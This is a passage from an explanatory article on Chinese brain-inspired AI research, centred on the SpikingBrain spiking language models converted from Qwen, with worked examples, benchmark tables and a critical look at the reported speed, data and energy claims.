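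Chip designers have tried to reduce the computing resources the detailed model requires. The 2020 system ran 12 million Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with 600 million connections, but took 125 seconds to simulate one second of activity. *BrainFuse* (2026), which builds on the work on internal complexity, fits about 38,000 of these neurons on a single chip and finds that they are more robust to noise. That could be useful in a sensor or a robot, but the networks are still far smaller than a language model.

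Richer neurons do not always improve results, either. In *Simple and complex spiking neurons*, Manna and colleagues (2022) used spike timing-dependent plasticity to train networks of three kinds of neuron to recognise digits and gestures. The more complex neurons reached the same high accuracy as the simple ones. All three kinds were much simpler than the Hodgkin–Huxley model, so the result is stronger evidence against adding detail for its own sake than against He and colleagues' design.

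The wider claims about general AI came mostly from publicity around the paper. In comments republished by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Li called scaling a route to general intelligence through external complexity and warned that it faced sustainability problems. Xinhua (2024) presented internal complexity as another route, and Live Science ran the headline *Novel Chinese computing architecture 'inspired by human brain' can lead to AGI*. He et al. themselves proposed richer neurons as a way to build "larger and more efficient AI models", an aim compatible with scaling. CASIA later drew on internal complexity for its SpikingBrain language models.

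### Do biological learning rules scale?

A small experiment can show that a learning rule works and how much computation each step takes, but it provides much less evidence about how the rule will behave in a network thousands of times larger. Even in 2026, the largest network whose size Li and colleagues give had 3.4 million parameters, about one thirty-thousandth of the 100 billion that Xu and Poo cited.

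One reason for doubt is that the signal may fade in deeper networks. In a three-layer network, a change at the output travels back past only one layer of neurons, the same distance as in Poo's experiment. If 30 percent of a change passed back at each step, less than 3 percent would remain after three steps and about six parts in a million after ten. A designer could amplify the signal, but that would also amplify any error in its direction.

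Feedback alignment, one of the compromises that Xu and Poo mentioned, uses fixed random weights, which worked on small problems but impaired performance on larger ones. Researchers then proposed extra circuits that learn to copy the forward weights more closely, but this brings back much of what feedback alignment was meant to avoid.

Backpropagation was also confined to small networks until GPUs and large data sets arrived, so supporters of biological rules have a fair reason to keep experimenting. But backpropagation has since been refined for years, and chips and software have been built around it, so a replacement now has to offer a large advantage to justify switching.

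The search for a new learning rule continues at the institutions where Xu worked. CEBSIT's *New Brain-Inspired Learning Framework* (2025) describes a project led by Wang Zuoren at the joint brain centre, with Liu Chenglin, Xu's co-author from 2016. They proposed replacing both backpropagation and the usual measure of error with a second network that sends learning signals down from the top. Zhang has meanwhile worked on spiking networks for brain implants, including algorithms and a dedicated chip for reading neural signals. Low power use is very important in an implant, where a network can be useful without billions of parameters.

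*Toward the Co-evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science* reports that participants at a 2026 forum of the China Computer Federation, a professional society for computer scientists, agreed that brain mechanisms remain hard to turn into working algorithms and systems. They blamed barriers between brain researchers, algorithm designers and computer engineers. They still wanted future AI to depend less on backpropagation and to adopt local learning and more varied structures, much as Xu and Poo had. They also suggested testing models through brain–computer interfaces, which let researchers intervene in a living brain and see whether a proposed mechanism causes the behaviour. Xu and Poo had also called the development of new learning algorithms "a challenging task that requires in-depth interaction between neuroscience and AI".

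## Brain-inspired language models, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, CASIA introduced SpikingBrain (瞬悉), a family of language models with billions of parameters. The models use pulses, but none of the learning rules from Xu's earlier experiments. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) took a conventional model that was already trained, replaced some of its parts and trained it further with ordinary backpropagation. Xu and Li Guoqi supervised the project and are the paper's corresponding authors. Pan Yuqi, a doctoral student in Li's group, designed the architectures with Chou Yuhong. The journal version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

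### Why long texts are slow

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and relates each token to all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. For every token the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current query q with the key k of every token so far. The better the match, the more that token's value v contributes to the result:

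output = (sum of exp(q·k) × v) ÷ (sum of exp(q·k)).

Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000 tokens. The model also has to store the key and value of every token it has read.

Linear attention removes the exponential. The output is then the sum of (q·k) × v, which equals q × (sum of k × v), and the sum in brackets does not depend on the query. The model can keep it as a running total, add k × v for each new token, and discard the token's key and value. If keys and values are single numbers, three tokens with keys of 1, 2 and 3 and values of 4, 1 and 2 give a running total of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. A query of 0.5 then returns 6, the same result as computing each token's contribution separately. A fourth token with a key of 1 and a value of 5 raises the total to 17. Each token takes the same amount of work,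 so a text twice as long takes only twice as long to process, and the memory does not grow.

The disadvantage is that many different texts could produce a total of 12. Real models keep a large table of totals, which preserves more detail, but the table has a fixed size and a long text eventually overloads it.

Pan and colleagues compare this running memory to human memory, which also compresses what it takes in and keeps updating it. Li told *China Science Daily* in July 2026 that the project started in 2023 from a similar thought, that people do not memorise everything but constantly update what they know and naturally forget. The analogy is reasonable, but linear attention came out of efforts to make transformers faster. Commercial developers such as Moonshot AI, with its Kimi Linear model, use it without claiming to imitate the brain.

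### Two models made from Qwen

Both SpikingBrain models started as Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. In SpikingBrain-7B, some layers use ordinary attention but look back only about 4,000 tokens, which captures exact local wording. They alternate with layers that use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of information from further back. A gate lets old content fade from this memory.

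SpikingBrain-76B runs two kinds of attention in parallel in each of its 28 layers. One is always linear. The other is limited to a short window in 24 layers and is full attention in the remaining four, so the model's memory use still grows somewhat with the length of the text. The extra parameters come from a mixture of experts, which Pan and colleagues built by making many copies of sections of the 7-billion-parameter model and training further so that the copies diverged. In most layers, a token passes through one of 16 selectable experts and one that is always active, so the model uses about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters at a time.

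### From activations to pulses

The pulses are a separate addition. Pan and colleagues removed the spiking neuron's leak, which made large-scale training unstable, and let the normally fixed threshold move with the size of the signals:

threshold = (average absolute activation) ÷ k,

where an activation is a number passing between layers and k is normally 3. The number of pulses is the activation divided by the threshold, rounded to a whole number.

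For activations of 0.04, −0.4, 0.76 and 1.2, the average absolute size is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.2 and the pulse counts are 0, −2, 4 and 6. Multiplying the counts by the threshold gives 0, −0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, close to the original activations. If all four activations were ten times larger, the threshold would be too, and the counts would stay the same. A weak or strong overall signal therefore doesn't by itself make a neuron stop firing or fire constantly.

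Sending six separate pulses for a count of 6 would be slow. The most compact scheme uses time slots worth 1, 2 and 4, so 6 takes two pulses, 4 takes one, −2 takes one negative pulse and 0 takes none. The example then uses four pulses in twelve slots, leaving 67 percent of the slots empty. In SpikingBrain-7B, 69.15 percent of the slots are empty. Three slots are enough for 94.1 percent of the values, and larger values need more. Only 18.4 percent of the channels send no pulse at all, so the share of empty slots is not the share of silent neurons.

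A pulse train of this kind is a rounded number written in binary. The AI industry routinely rounds models' numbers to save computation, and here it reduced accuracy only slightly. When Pan and colleagues added pulses to SpikingBrain-7B and rounded its weights to 8 bits, its average score on seven tests fell from 69.98 to 68.75 percent. The larger model's average fell from 73.04 to 71.33 percent. Adapting the smaller model took about an hour and a half on a single GPU.

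SpikingBrain differs considerably from internal complexity, the proposal by Li, Xu and others to make each neuron more complex. Its neuron is simpler than the integrate-and-fire neuron, and Pan and colleagues rejected the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model as too slow for language models. Li still told *China Science Daily* that the larger aim was to turn each computing unit from a point into a "small universe" with complex behaviour of its own.

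### Test scores and the 2 percent claim

Before adding any pulses, Pan and colleagues compared the models with Qwen2.5-7B and several others on multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers academic subjects, CMMLU and C-Eval are its Chinese counterparts, HellaSwag tests common sense, and ARC-C tests school science. The team tested the two model sizes with different software, so Qwen2.5-7B has two sets of scores.

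| Model | MMLU | CMMLU | C-Eval | HellaSwag | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 65.84 | 71.58 | 69.80 | 70.89 | 43.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same software | 74.21 | 81.73 | 81.60 | 72.81 | 44.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.74 | 52.44 | 51.46 | 71.60 | 51.96 |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 73.58 | 78.83 | 78.89 | 73.31 | 42.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same software | 75.31 | 81.50 | 81.68 | 73.37 | 43.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.57 | 52.94 | 49.26 | 79.15 | 46.21 |

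SpikingBrain-7B matches Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and HellaSwag. Its large lead on the Chinese tests comes mostly from Qwen, because Llama was trained on little Chinese text. SpikingBrain-76B scores lower on all five tests than the model it came from, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The extra parameters recovered most of the performance lost when the attention mechanism was changed.

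Pan and colleagues emphasise that they reached this level with about 2 percent of the usual data. They trained on some 150 billion tokens, and say a model built from scratch normally needs around 10 trillion. But they started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to their own comparison. Counting those, SpikingBrain-7B has been trained on more text than Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The 2 percent figure is a fair measure of the data needed to change the attention in an existing model, but it is not evidence that a brain-inspired model can learn a language from less text.

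### Where the speed comes from

The best-known result is the time the model takes to produce its first token after receiving a long text. With 1 million tokens on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, SpikingBrain-7B needed 1.05 seconds and Qwen2.5-7B needed 27.9 seconds, a 26.5-fold difference. With 4 million tokens on 128 chips, SpikingBrain-7B needed 1.07 seconds. Pan and colleagues could not run Qwen at that length, so they extrapolated from its shorter runs and estimated a speed-up of more than 100-fold. This estimate is plausible because Qwen's time grew 3.8-fold from 256,000 tokens to 1 million, with four times as many chips. The same growth again would take it to 105 seconds, 98 times as long as SpikingBrain.

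The advantage is smaller at more common input lengths. On one Chinese MetaX chip running the serving software vLLM, SpikingBrain-7B took 12.0 seconds to process 128,000 tokens and generate 128 more, while Qwen took 45.1 seconds. Mistral 7B, a French model that uses sliding-window attention and is not presented as brain-inspired, took 11.9 seconds.

The clearest evidence of what causes the speed-up is an experiment in which Pan and colleagues modified a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, one component at a time:

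| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | First token after 128,000 tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.6 seconds | 61.78 |
| Cheaper attention | 4.7 seconds | 56.08 |
| Pulses | 12.6 seconds | 61.17 |
| Cheaper attention and pulses | 4.7 seconds | 54.87 |

All of the gain in speed comes from attention. On a GPU the pulses are processed as ordinary whole numbers, so they don't change the speed. The mixture of experts, tested separately, made the model slightly slower.

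The same explanation applies to a test on an ordinary processor, where a SpikingBrain model with 1 billion parameters generated text up to 15.39 times faster than Llama 3.2 1B at a length of 256,000 tokens. Pan and colleagues ran the test on a desktop Intel processor using software for mobile devices, though *China Science Daily* described it as running on a phone.

SpikingBrain-7B's speed on long texts is useful only if the model can also find information in them, and its fixed-size memory makes this harder. The later SpikingBrain 2.0 paper reports that the model scored 17.21 percent at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and tracking items in a long text. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family as SpikingBrain-7B's parent model, scored 58.95 percent. The 4-million-token result measures only speed, at more than a hundred times the length at which the model did poorly on RULER.

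### The energy saving is a calculation

Pan and colleagues also report that pulses could cut energy use by 97.7 percent. They did not run the model on a neuromorphic chip. They took published figures for the energy of single operations on an older generation of chips and multiplied. A conventional 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding an 8-bit weight takes about 0.03, and an activation causes 1.13 pulses on average, so the pulse version needs

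1.13 × 0.03 ≈ 0.034 picojoules,

about a forty-fourth as much. Part of this has nothing to do with pulses. An 8-bit multiplication and addition on a conventional chip takes 0.23 picojoules, so rounding alone gives a 6.5-fold saving. Pulses provide the remaining factor of 6.8, equal to a saving of 85.2 percent over a conventional 8-bit model.

The 85.2 percent saving covers only arithmetic. A chip also uses energy to fetch weights from memory, and it can skip a fetch only for the 18.4 percent of channels that send no pulses. If a conventional 8-bit chip used half its energy on arithmetic and half on fetching weights, the pulses would save about 52 percent of the total (0.5 × 85.2 + 0.5 × 18.4). The real saving could be smaller, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, because memory delivers weights in blocks that mix active and inactive channels, and the circuits that detect and route pulses also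 need power.

Other research on spiking language models has the same gap. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu Han, Qiu and colleagues (2026), including Xu Bo and Li, used positive and negative pulses to halve the number of time steps and replace dense multiplications with sparse additions. They offer the design as inspiration for future neuromorphic chips. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) scaled a different pulse code to 1.5 billion parameters and also estimated energy from the number of pulses. Their model came close to conventional ones at understanding language but was clearly worse at predicting text.

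### Training on Chinese chips

Training the first SpikingBrain models was also a test of whether Chinese hardware could train a large model. Pan and colleagues used hundreds of C550 chips from the Shanghai company MetaX, and the chips ran for more than two weeks without interruption. During training they delivered 23.4 percent of their theoretical computing power, close to the 25.8 percent that Nvidia's A800 chips achieved with the same set-up. A C550 ran the finished 7-billion-parameter model at 77 to 93 percent of the speed of an Nvidia A100, doing best on longer texts.

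In the interview with *China Science Daily*, Li called this the hardest part of the project because the team had to build almost everything from scratch, from basic operations to the training framework. It is an engineering result, but a conventional model could have demonstrated it equally well.

### SpikingBrain 2.0

In April 2026 the team released a smaller successor with about 5 billion parameters, again with Xu and Li as corresponding authors. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B-Instruct into this model and Qwen3-VL-4B into a second version that handles images.

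Most of the changes address the first version's weak memory. Of the 36 layers, 26 use an improved linear attention with several running memories. A gate selects which memories each token reads and updates, so that new material does not overwrite everything at once. Nine other layers store every key and value, as a conventional transformer does, but they divide the text into blocks, compare the query with a summary of each block, and search only the best matches. With 512,000 tokens, they search 12 blocks of about 4,000 tokens each, or 9.4 percent of the text. The last layer keeps full attention.

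Pan and colleagues liken this selective memory to the way the hippocampus and the cortex filter signals. To choose the layers, they replaced the attention in one layer at a time and kept a fuller record wherever the scores dropped sharply. The score on the 32,000-token RULER test rose from 17.21 to 50.87 percent, compared with 85.62 percent for the parent model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The score improved partly because ten layers now store the whole text again, so the memory is no longer purely compressed.

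The retreat also reduced the speed-up. With 4 million tokens of input on 32 H100 chips, SpikingBrain 2.0 produced its first token after 46 seconds and Qwen3-4B after 470, a 10.13-fold difference. This time the team measured both models. On eight A100 chips, SpikingBrain 2.0 could handle 10 million tokens, though it took almost two hours to produce the first token, while Qwen3-4B ran out of memory at 4 million. With 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B generated each new token faster.

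Conversion itself took much less training. The language model needed 14 billion tokens before instruction training, compared with 150 billion for the first version, and 4,656 hours of A100 time in total. One reason is distillation, in which the converted model learns to reproduce the internal signals and predictions of the original Qwen model. After 3 billion tokens, the new model had recovered 96.4 percent of the original's MMLU score.

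Pan and colleagues put SpikingBrain 2.0's overall performance at more than 95 percent of Qwen3-4B's. This figure uses the base version of Qwen3-4B, which averages 69.58 on eight tests, compared with SpikingBrain's 66.31. But they converted the model from the instruction-trained version, which averages 74.13, and SpikingBrain reaches 89 percent of that score. RULER accounts for more than half of the shortfall. The gap is wider in difficult mathematics. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school competition, the best SpikingBrain 2.0 model solved 46.67 percent and its Qwen teacher solved 76.67 percent.

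The new version comes in two number formats. The format for neuromorphic chips turns 8-bit whole numbers into pulses, leaves 64.31 percent of the time slots empty and lowers the average score by 0.69 percent. The format for current Nvidia chips uses 8-bit floating-point numbers and no pulses. It cut the time to the first token by a factor of 2.52 at 250,000 tokens, but by factors of only 1.03 to 1.49 at the longer lengths tested.

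Pan and colleagues designed a circuit for the pulse format and simulated it in detail, a step beyond the multiplication in the first paper. It took up 70.6 percent less area than a conventional 8-bit circuit and drew 46.5 percent less power at 500 megahertz. Nobody has reported manufacturing it. Lower power also doesn't guarantee lower energy use, because energy depends on how long the job takes. The circuit receives each number over seven time steps. If a conventional circuit of the same size finishes the multiplication in one step, the pulse circuit would use 0.535 × 7 ≈ 3.7 times as much energy for the same work. The comparison doesn't include the speed of the two circuits, so it doesn't show whether pulses save energy.

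In July 2026, *China Science Daily* mentioned only versions 1.0 and 2.0, and a limited search found no later release. Li said the team next wanted to reproduce the brain's several levels of memory in a large model, build an open platform for simulating very large networks of detailed neurons, and develop more efficient brain-inspired chips.

### What conversion makes possible, and what it rules out

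SpikingBrain's knowledge of language comes from Qwen, which also serves as the teacher model in version 2.0. This fits the position Xu and Mu-ming Poo took in 2023, that large models are the foundation and the brain can suggest ways to make them cheaper. It fits less well with the description in *China Science Daily* of a model that need not follow the scaling laws. SpikingBrain avoids large-scale training because Alibaba has already done it for Qwen. The method will have new models to convert only if developers keep training large conventional ones.

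Conversion lets a small group try out a new architecture on a capable model within days, but it favours architectures that stay close to the transformer. When Pan and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B with the same 5 billion tokens each time, sliding-window attention left its MMLU score almost unchanged at 61.74. The mixture of windows and linear attention scored 56.08, and linear attention alone, the closest of the three to a purely compressed memory, scored 39.87. A network of richly detailed neurons would be further from a transformer than any of these, so a low score after conversion would be weak evidence of what it could learn from the start. Testing that would require training it from scratch, the expense conversion was meant to avoid.

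Li told *China Science Daily* that the hardest thing was to know that the direction had value and still have to admit that it was far from really working.
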